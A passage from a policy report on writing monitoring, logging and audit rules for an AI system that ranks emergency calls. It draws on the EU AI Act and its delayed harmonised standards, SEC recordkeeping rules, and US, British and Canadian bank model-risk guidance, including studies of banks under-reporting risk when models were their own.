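The biggest disputes since then have been over which records firms must keep. The SEC and the industry's self-regulator have fined firms over $1.1 billion since 2022 for failing to preserve business messages sent outside approved channels, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). Broker-dealers must keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule, undefined, since 1961. The SEC's agenda set October 2026 for a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

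The firms were penalized for not preserving messages, so the penalties are little evidence of whether the audit-trail test works. They do show how expensive an undefined scope can be. The logging annex avoids an undefined scope for the emergency calls by listing the fields to be logged.

A drafter must also decide which version of a record counts. The SEC's audit trail covers a broker-dealer's final daily record of trades, not every update during the day. An emergency system might revise its ranking several times during a call, and an early ranking could determine where the nearest ambulance goes, so the rule should treat every ranking shown to a dispatcher as a record.

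Broker-dealers must keep communications for three years and investment advisers for five, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. SIFMA, a securities industry association, wants three years for both and argues that nothing justifies the difference. A drafter who records the reasons for each period, as in the schedule above, can answer such objections more easily.

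### What authorities may demand

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority that gives its reasons can require a provider to supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance and to give access to the automatic logs the provider controls. Authorities also have full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, where their tasks require it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if audits and tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

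Article 21 doesn't mention deployers such as the ambulance service, though the service has a general duty to cooperate and authorities have the ordinary powers of EU product surveillance, including inspections. But the clinicians' verdicts and crew reports are neither automatic logs nor the provider's documents, so a drafter should name them in the rule.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office more powers over the systems that it alone supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Office can order access to such a system, demand explanations, appoint independent auditors and require an operator to keep data and documents.

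The Act lists the retention order as an addition to the ordinary surveillance powers, which suggests that national authorities may lack it. Without it, an authority that began investigating a call five months after it happened could lose the log a month later. A national rule should include this power, since an investigator often can't tell at the start which records will matter.

Access can also fail for practical reasons, such as when a cloud company holds the logs. The SEC has long required outside companies that hold a broker-dealer's records to promise examiners access. Cloud companies objected that they couldn't provide records their customers controlled, so the SEC now lets them promise instead to assist with access and not obstruct it, provided the broker-dealer can reach the records without their help. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* asks the SEC to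 abolish these promises and reports that some cloud companies refuse to give them. For the ambulance service, a yearly trial in which it exports one month's records would probably be more useful than a signed promise.

The SEC requires systems to produce records both in a form people can read and in one common software can process, because a printout or PDF of a huge spreadsheet slows down an examination.

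### What auditors need and what developers can keep secret

An outside auditor can recompute the ambulance service's figures without seeing how the developer built the system. Other questions require more access:

| Question | What the auditor needs | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reported miss rate correct? | Coded entries, verdicts, chances of selection and the service's calculation method | Scores and thresholds |
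| Did the clinicians judge the calls correctly? | A random sample of recordings and crew reports | Callers' privacy |
| Does the monitor still give the scores in the log? | A way to run selected calls through it | The monitor's behaviour, which a rival could copy |
| Why did the system fail? | Documentation, perhaps training data and source code | The developer's design |

The auditor should choose the recordings, because the service might otherwise pick easy ones. A modest sample is enough to find a common problem. If the clinicians had misjudged 5% of the audited calls, a random sample of 100 of those calls would include at least one mistake more than 99% of the time, while a random sample of 30 would include none about one time in five.

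Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. A rule can add practical safeguards, such as requiring the auditor to work on a computer at the service's premises, take away only the results, sign a confidentiality agreement, and agree not to work for the developer's competitors for a fixed period. Keeping thresholds confidential is especially sensible for systems such as fraud monitors, because a fraudster who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it.

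A developer may reasonably use secrecy to limit where the auditor works and what the auditor publishes, but should not be able to use it to prevent the recomputation. If a contract between the developer and the ambulance service forbids disclosing the monitor's scores, the rule should override that term for authorised auditors.

Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when it is no longer needed. This protects callers and developers, but it means an authority can't keep its own copy of the logs indefinitely in case someone challenges its findings. It should instead keep the program it used, the results and a fingerprint of the data. If the operator still has the original records, another auditor can then check them against the fingerprint and repeat the calculation.

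## Dividing the detail between law, standards and firms

The clauses for the ambulance service now specify details such as how many clinicians judge a call and how long the service keeps a recording. A parliament can't revise all of that whenever the technology changes. If it leaves the detail out, though, operators and inspectors will argue about what the law means. EU product law deals with this by moving technical detail into standards, and the AI Act does the same.

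### How a law delegates detail to a standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and its sister organisation for electrical technology, CENELEC.
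2. A committee writes the draft. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, and anyone interested can send comments through them. A second, formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
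5. After the citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to those requirements. According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the provider doesn't comply. If the emergency-call developer followed a cited standard on logging, an inspector would need evidence to claim that its logs breached Article 12, but the standard wouldn't help the developer in a dispute about accuracy.

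A provider can follow the standard or show in some other way that it satisfies the law. This freedom allows the law to stay general without making the standard a prescriptive rule.

### Whether a small firm can really choose

A small firm may gain little from the freedom to choose its own method. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, an article about access to standards, describes other ways of proving compliance as often costly. Suppose a developer with 12 employees finds a way to estimate missed errors with half as many human reviews as the standard's method needs. It would have to write a technical argument that its method is as good, probably pay a statistician to check it, and persuade ambulance services to accept it, when they may ask for the standard in their invitations to bid. Following the standard is likely to be cheaper unless the developer has many customers.

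For some systems, the law makes it more expensive to comply without using harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system can assess the system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do it. The emergency-call developer may assess its own system whether or not it has applied the standards.

The freedom to choose a method is more useful if the standard leaves the method open too. The Commission's review criteria seem at first to rule this out, because they require a standard to prevent arbitrary choices and to include reproducible, objective tests of compliance. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of one of the AI drafts, Adam Leon Smith explains that such a standard cannot let providers pick from a list of controls, although some international standards do.

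A statistical obligation could probably still meet these criteria. If the standard fixes the largest acceptable false alarm rate and the smallest acceptable power, two testers should reach the same verdict on any method the provider chooses. A standard that let each provider set its own error limit would be much harder to defend.

### The AI Act's late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the adopted text. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, logging, and quality management with post-market monitoring. The standards were due by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date and a later one in August.

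In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were how detailed the technical requirements should be, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Anyone drafting a monitoring rule also has to decide how much technical detail to include, and sending that question to a committee had not resolved it.

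ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, could not fill the gap because, the Commission found, it defines risk differently and has a different overall objective. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. An ambulance service could manage its own legal and financial risks well and still leave callers in danger.

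In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for comment. If a draft's public enquiry had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

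This saves time, but a mistake pointed out during the enquiry could remain in the first edition. If the Commission cited that edition, providers that followed it would have a presumption of conformity, even for the mistaken part.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to arrive. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was two years after the committee approved the project and nearly three and a half years after the first request.

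The other standards are still in preparation. The logging standard is not due until May 2027, later than the target of late 2026.

The European Union gave late standards as a reason for amending the Act in 2026. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. A legislature that delegates detail to a committee therefore needs a usable fallback in case the committee is late.

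### What EN 18286 asks on monitoring

Open sources show the outline of EN 18286's monitoring requirements, but not the clauses. The free preview of the October 2025 draft contains the introduction and the table of contents, which lists sections on monitoring during operation, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The post-market monitoring section is about two pages long. The committee could still change the text before publication.

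The introduction defines "quality" as compliance with all of the AI Act's requirements for providers. The requirements apply to a broad range of AI systems, and a provider can implement them in a way that suits its size. Article 17 of the Act, which the standard is meant to cover, requires a provider to have procedures for post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and to specify how often it tests its system.

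So EN 18286 looks like a management-based rule. Two pages that have to suit both hiring software and medical scanners are unlikely to contain an error limit or a minimum sample size. As Adam Leon Smith describes the draft, the presumption of conformity would concern Article 17. The emergency-call developer could then rely on EN 18286 to show that it had organised its monitoring properly, even though its system ranked 3% of calls too low. It would still be unclear whether 3% was "appropriate" under Article 15, and the standard on accuracy isn't ready.

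### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being made. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who the experts represented.

One criticism of standards is that people have to pay to read rules with legal effects. DIN, the German standards body, sells its edition of draft EN 18286 from €149.80. Ten documents at that price would cost a developer about €1,500, which is probably less than the cost of the staff time needed to study them. The price is a more serious obstacle for a patient group that wants to know what protection callers have.

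The EU's Court of Justice has partly dealt with this. In 2016 it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits then asked the European Commission for free access to four of them, and in March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once it has cited them. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since October.

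But the Commission doesn't think the ruling covers drafts, agendas or minutes, because they have no legal effect and releasing them would harm the standards bodies' business. The public enquiry lets outsiders comment before the text is final, but it is less useful to people who can't easily get the draft. A reader of Adam Leon Smith's overview asked where people outside the process could find a copy.

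The Commission replied to concerns about industry's weight by saying that writing technical specifications takes industrial expertise and that companies are the main users of them. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission has no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, and a head count doesn't show who writes the text.

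There is better evidence that other interests take part. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. ANEC, which represents consumers, reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed from the beginning. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

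Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers. This is a good reason not to copy the no-conflict requirement, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because experts can name their employers and stay on the committee.

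The third criticism is that engineers end up making value judgements. The European Commission (2025) conceded that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards, but said its request called for inclusiveness and expertise in those rights. Inviting more people helps, but the committee still has to make the same decisions. Statisticians can calculate how many calls reviewers must check to detect a doubled error rate, but how many misranked callers a society should tolerate is a value judgement, so elected lawmakers, or a regulator who answers to them, should set that number.

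The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her office's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and is trying to involve civil society more.

Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. The request isn't binding. It also leaves open whether the public interest that opened finished standards extends to minutes and lists of participants, a legal question she had raised in a letter to the Commission in April.

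### Voluntary guidance and licensed private regulators

The United States has relied more on voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, advises organisations to monitor how an AI system functions and behaves in use. It also recommends a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, incident response and changes to the system.

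Anyone can read the framework for free, and NIST can revise it without a legislature's approval. But it sets no error limit or sample size, and by itself it creates no duty or presumption of conformity. The ambulance service could use it as a checklist when writing its plan, but a regulator could not use it to stop a service whose monitor had failed.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose giving private bodies a much larger role. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators would compete to develop better methods. The government would check whether they achieved the outcomes and could withdraw their licences.

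For emergency calls, the government might set a limit of 40 missed errors per 10,000 calls. One private regulator might require monthly audits by clinicians, and another might combine a smaller audit with an AI reviewer. If the second method worked as well and cost less, ambulance services would switch to it without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. A rural service could buy a complete procedure instead of designing its own.

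The proposal depends on whether the government can measure the outcome without relying on the private regulators. If it can't, companies have an incentive to choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies similarly gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them. Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger of capture and rely on government oversight to prevent it. That oversight is feasible for emergency calls, because public clinicians could judge a random sample of each regulator's calls. It would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot. A small country may also have too few ambulance services to support even two competing regulators.

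### When the rule should name a technique

An open rule works poorly when nobody can measure the result. Dispatchers may need to take over within a minute if the ranking system fails, but a complete failure might happen only once in five years, so the service can't report a meaningful success rate. The rule should instead require a control that switches to manual ranking and two drills a year.

Records that several organisations will combine also need common definitions, like those in the logging annex. Suppose a regulator wants to pool data from ten ambulance services on callers who need an interpreter, because no single service has enough such calls. The rule then has to specify even small details, such as whether a call starts when the phone rings or when a dispatcher answers.

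Small firms often need certainty about how to comply more than freedom to choose their own method. Even if clinicians reviewed every call, a rural service with 1,000 calls a month could barely satisfy the earlier trigger clause, which requires a 90% chance of detecting a doubled error rate within two months. Such a service needs specific instructions, such as to pool its audit with those of neighbouring services. The regulator can publish a complete method that counts as compliance for small services, while larger ones remain free to use something else.

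Finally, giving services a choice of methods is pointless when one method is settled and cheap. The model clauses require random sampling and a monthly comparison with the telephone exchange's count. Letting each service propose an alternative to the monthly comparison would create work for the regulator and save almost nothing.

A named technique can still become outdated, so the drafter should let operators replace it with one they show performs at least as well. Operators can't show this where the result can't be measured, so a clause that names a technique there needs to be reviewed regularly, perhaps every five years.

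### The emergency-call duty in three versions

A prescriptive version of the duty might read:

> The operator shall run a monitor from the regulator's approved list on every ranking, and dispatchers shall review the 5% of calls it scores as most suspicious. Each month, two clinicians shall review 1,900 of the other calls, drawn at random. The operator shall report the errors they find.

A performance-based version:

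> The monitor shall miss no more than 40 errors per 10,000 calls in any quarter. The operator may use any monitor. It may estimate the rate of missed errors by any method that uses a random sample of reviewed calls and gives a 95% interval extending at most 20 per 10,000 on either side of the estimate. The operator shall restrict the system if the whole interval lies above 40 per 10,000.

And a management-based version:

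> The operator shall keep a plan that lists the ways a call could be misranked. For each one, the plan shall state what the operator measures, the level at which the operator acts and who decides. An independent reviewer shall examine the plan and its results every year. The operator shall correct within three months any weakness the reviewer finds.

The first two versions would initially take about the same amount of clinician time. If each clinician needs six minutes per call, the prescribed audit takes 1,140 hours a quarter. The second version would take 1,100 hours, because the service would have to review about 5,500 unflagged calls a quarter to reach the required precision, using a method based on the exact probabilities of small counts.

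If the monitor improved so that missed errors fell by half, the performance-based version would need only about 3,800 reviews, and the clinicians' time would drop to 760 hours. The prescribed audit would still take 1,140 hours, and the rural service couldn't do it at all because it doesn't have 1,900 calls a month to review. The management-based version is the hardest for a firm to budget for, because its cost depends mostly on how demanding the reviewer is.

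An inspector could check the prescriptive version in an hour by looking up the monitor on the list and counting the reviews. Checking the performance-based version requires a statistician and clinicians. Checking the management-based version requires people who understand both AI systems and emergency medicine, and two of them might disagree about the same plan.

The versions also differ in what an inspector learns. Suppose an update doubled the rate of missed errors from 40 to 80 per 10,000 calls. Under the prescriptive version, the clinicians would find about 16 errors a month instead of 8, and the operator would comply fully by reporting them. Under the performance-based version, the operator would almost certainly have to restrict the system after the next quarterly estimate. Under the management-based version, the result would depend on the level in the operator's own plan, which might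 be 50 or 100.

The approved list would probably go out of date fastest, because somebody has to test each new monitor before operators can use it. The limit of 40 would go out of date too. If good monitors came to miss only 5 errors per 10,000 calls, operators could use much worse ones and still comply. The regulator should review the limit regularly and have the power to tighten it. The management-based version has the least to amend, although a plan can turn into paperwork that the operator copies from one year to the next.

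### A mixed version

No single version is good enough for the ambulance service, but each is better than the others at something. A combined clause might read:

> The monitor shall miss no more than 40 errors per 10,000 calls in any quarter. The operator shall test whether the monitor meets this limit, using a method that meets the false alarm rate and power in the annex. A method in a standard that the regulator has recognised counts as meeting them. The operator may use another method after showing, on past or simulated data, that it meets them. The operator shall record its monitor, alert threshold, sample size, test and fallback in a plan, and shall follow that plan. Until the regulator recognises a standard, the regulator shall provide a free method that counts as meeting the annex requirements.

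The table assigns each element to the place where the right people can decide it and change it:

| Element | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on missed errors | Law | It determines how much danger callers must accept |
| What counts as an error | Law | A narrower definition would loosen the limit |
| Largest false alarm rate and smallest power | Law | They divide the risk of a wrong verdict between callers and the operator |
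| Restriction of the system and notice to the regulator | Law | The regulator must be able to enforce both |
| Minimum log fields and retention periods | Law | Operators need a clear legal basis for keeping personal data |
| Export format for the log fields | Standard | Every service needs the same one, and it will change |
| Sampling, weighting and calculation of intervals | Standard | Statisticians can settle these on technical grounds |
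| Ready-made audit for small services | Standard | One group of experts can design it for everyone |
| Monitor and alert threshold | Firm's plan | They change with each new version |
| Sample size and choice of test | Firm's plan | They depend on the number of calls |
| Fallback and form of the restrictions | Firm's plan | They depend on how many dispatchers are available |

Some of these assignments are debatable, including who should set the required power. The legislature or regulator should choose the figure, with the standards committee advising on it and explaining its consequences. The committee would understand power better than most legislators, but the choice also affects how well callers are protected. If the committee lowered the required power from 90% to 50%, an operator could miss a doubled error rate half the time without breaking any rule, and callers would lose much of the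 protection the limit was meant to give them.

Because the operator must follow its own plan, an inspector has something simple to check between audits. If the plan sets an alert threshold of 0.60 and the log shows 0.75, the operator is in breach, whatever its error rate. The operator can change the threshold, but it must first test the new one and amend the plan.

The last sentence of the clause is there because of what happened to the AI Act. The regulator's interim method can be cruder than a good standard, for example a fixed random sample with a fixed trigger, and it may cost operators more. But with an interim method the duty could start on time, and firms that found it too expensive would have a reason to help finish the standard.

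## What bank model-risk rules show

The combined clause lets the ambulance service choose how to measure its own errors. Similarly, supervisors have for decades let banks build their own models of loan defaults and trading losses, and American agencies have published guidance on how to control those models. Banking therefore provides a record of how rules that leave the method open work over time, and of what firms report when a lower figure saves them money.

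### The guidance of 2011

Model risk is the potential for harm when somebody relies on a model that is wrong, or uses a sound model for a job it doesn't fit. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, to explain how banks should manage this risk. The guidance covered models for lending, pricing, capital and much else, and it left the choice of technique to the bank.

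Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", or critical examination of a model by people who understand it, have no stake in its approval and have enough authority to force changes. The agencies wanted independent reviewers because they had observed that a model's users rarely question a result that works in their favour.

Validation had three elements. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of small firms will default on their loans within a year.

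- To judge conceptual soundness, validators examine the design and the data. They might find that all the data came from boom years, or that a tiny change in one input makes the prediction jump.
- Ongoing monitoring checks that the code and inputs still work as designed, compares the model with others, and tracks how often staff override it.
- Outcomes analysis compares the predicted 2% with the defaults that happened. Backtesting is one form of it.

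The advice on overrides would suit the ambulance service well. If staff override a model often, or their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. Banks were also supposed to test the old and adjusted versions of a model against the same outcomes before switching.

Under SR 11-7, banks had to review each model at least once a year, and if outcomes fell consistently outside the acceptable range, the model "should be redeveloped". But each bank chose its own range. In the terms used for the emergency calls, SR 11-7 was therefore a management-based rule, though it required statistical measurement.

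### What the agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The three elements of validation survive, but most of the firm instructions around them have gone:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
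|---|---|---|
| Results stay outside the bank's own range | Model "should be redeveloped" | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Periodic review | At least yearly | Timing depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with controls |
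| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |

The agencies attribute the change to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They argue that a practice that suits one bank may be useless to another with different risks. Part of the industry had asked for a similar change. In October 2025, the CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, urged the government to promote a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk (CBA, 2025).

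Scaling the rules to the size of the bank and the importance of the model makes sense. A small bank with one bought-in credit model gains little from the paperwork of a global trading house, and a yearly review of a model that hardly matters wastes a validator's time. But this doesn't explain why "should be redeveloped" became "may be warranted", because the original sentence already applied only when a model kept failing by the bank's own standard.

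SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a conventional program that scores payments for fraud but not to a generative model that does the same job. A scope that depends on the technique can become outdated just as a prescribed technique can. If an ambulance regulator wrote its rule this way, the service could escape the rule by replacing its ranking system with a generative one, and callers would face the same danger as before.

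### Whether it is still an obligation

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that SR 11-7 had no such sentence. But a rule the agencies adopted in 2021 had already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance.

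A footnote keeps some power in reserve. Supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. How much that is worth depends on what counts as unsafe, and in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed it. Under the rule described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice must be contrary to prudent standards and must also

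- have materially harmed the bank's finances, or
- be likely, if it continues, to harm them materially or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

A mere possibility of harm isn't enough. Regulators can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix a problem, if such harm "could reasonably be expected" or the bank has broken a banking law. The rule took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

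Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but 3% default two years in a row. If the bank has set its own threshold at 4%, it does not have to consider recalibrating the model. If the threshold is 2.5%, the bank should consider recalibrating, but an examiner could criticise it for deciding not to only by showing that the practice was imprudent and threatened the bank's finances. That would be difficult for one portfolio at a large bank, and harder still for a chatbot that misinforms customers, since most of the damage falls on the customers. The authorities could act if the chatbot broke a consumer protection law.

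SR 26-2 is not a statistical monitoring obligation by the definition used for the ambulance service, because it doesn't fix the quantity, the precision or the limit, and it doesn't compel anyone to act. The enforceable duty is much more general, namely that a bank must not endanger itself. The comparison in *The Model Has Changed*, by Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong of the consultancy Protiviti, shows that yearly reviews and most of the listed monitoring checks have disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that the agencies have not lowered their expectations of sound practice.

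Critics of the August rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early warning of financial trouble, and that examiners would now have to wait until the trouble appeared. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that the link did not match supervisory experience. They also cited the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners can still make informal "supervisory observations", but banks are free to ignore them.

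That argument has some force, because an examiner who spends a week on missing documents has less time for the balance sheet. For model risk, though, waiting until financial harm is likely loses most of the benefit of monitoring, which is finding a failing model while losses are still small. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the higher threshold for criticism because of AI-related risks.

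### What happened to generative AI

In April, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not issued it by early December. Without it, the three agencies have no joint follow-up to the exclusion.

The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Its particular concern is agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. The column also warns banks against reading the exclusion as permission. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, had found SR 11-7 to be a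 "rule" even though it was labeled guidance. But that finding concerned whether the agencies had to submit SR 11-7 to Congress, so it is weak evidence that the guidance ever bound banks.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes the exclusion as a sign that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, and insists that banks must address its risks anyway. SR 26-2 supports this reading, since it leaves banks to choose suitable controls for whatever it doesn't cover. Examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI.

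On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, mainly for generative and agentic systems. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Examiners may classify a system by what happens if it fails rather than how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a better way to set a rule's scope than SR 26-2's, which excludes simple rule-based software as well as generative AI.

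Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework creates no duties for banks. The framework's monitoring section suggests that banks might match their metrics and thresholds to the possible consequences and watch for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. An examiner can ask about both but has no figure to compare the answers with.

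### Britain and Canada

Two other supervisors have kept more of the 2011 approach. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority issued its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025.

| | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
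| Firms | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approval to use their own models for capital | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded, and a model's output need not be a number | AI methods expressly included |
| Monitoring | Against the bank's own thresholds | Continuing performance tests and periodic revalidation | Throughout a model's life, in proportion to its risk |
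| Force | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectation, with a named senior manager responsible | Supervisory expectation |

Neither the British nor the Canadian text is a statute, and neither sets an error limit. But a British bank that ignored SS1/23 would have to explain itself to its supervisor, and a particular executive would have to answer for it. That gives the bank a reason to take its own thresholds seriously, though it could still choose lenient ones.

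### What banks reported when the figures were their own

Under the Basel II capital rules, which many countries adopted from 2007, a bank with its supervisor's approval could estimate each borrower's chance of default. A formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. For a typical €100 million company loan, the formula requires about €9.2 million of capital if the chance of default is 2% and about €7.4 million if it is 1%, so a bank that lowered its estimate from 2% to 1% could hold a fifth less capital.

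*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) examines the results in Germany. Banks there moved their loan portfolios to the new approach in stages, so for some years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older, cruder rules. The researchers used loan-level data to compare the two groups, and the banks' estimates with the defaults that followed.

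The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under their own models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the older rules, yet they carried lower capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk and priced it. The low estimates could have been an honest mistake, because the financial crisis began soon after the switch and a model built on calm years would have underestimated defaults anyway. The order in which portfolios switched also wasn't random, so the comparison wasn't a true experiment. Even with these limitations, the higher interest rates are hard to explain if the banks didn't know about the risk.

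In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied the trading risk that large American, Canadian and European banks reported from 2002 to 2012. They counted exceptions, as in the Basel backtest. A sound model should produce about 0.63 of them in a quarter of 63 trading days. A bank had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after its equity fell, so its reported risk had been too low when it could least afford more capital.

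Turbulent markets could reduce a bank's equity and cause exceptions at the same time. The researchers therefore also used a jump in the Basel penalty scale, which gives some banks more to gain from under-reporting than others, and found that banks with more to gain under-reported more. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared the estimates that several American banks gave for the same shared loans, so any differences could not be due to the banks having different borrowers. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a whole portfolio, the estimated chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point.

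Firms do not always understate their risk, though. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The banks greatly overstated their risk, partly because they underestimated how much diversification reduced it. This is consistent with the other studies, since a well-capitalised bank in a quiet market gains little by reporting less risk. It suggests that a regulator should expect the bias to change with a firm's circumstances and shouldn't correct every report by the same amount.

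### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, a London portfolio of credit derivatives run by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, and its reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. The traders then enlarged their positions, and the portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

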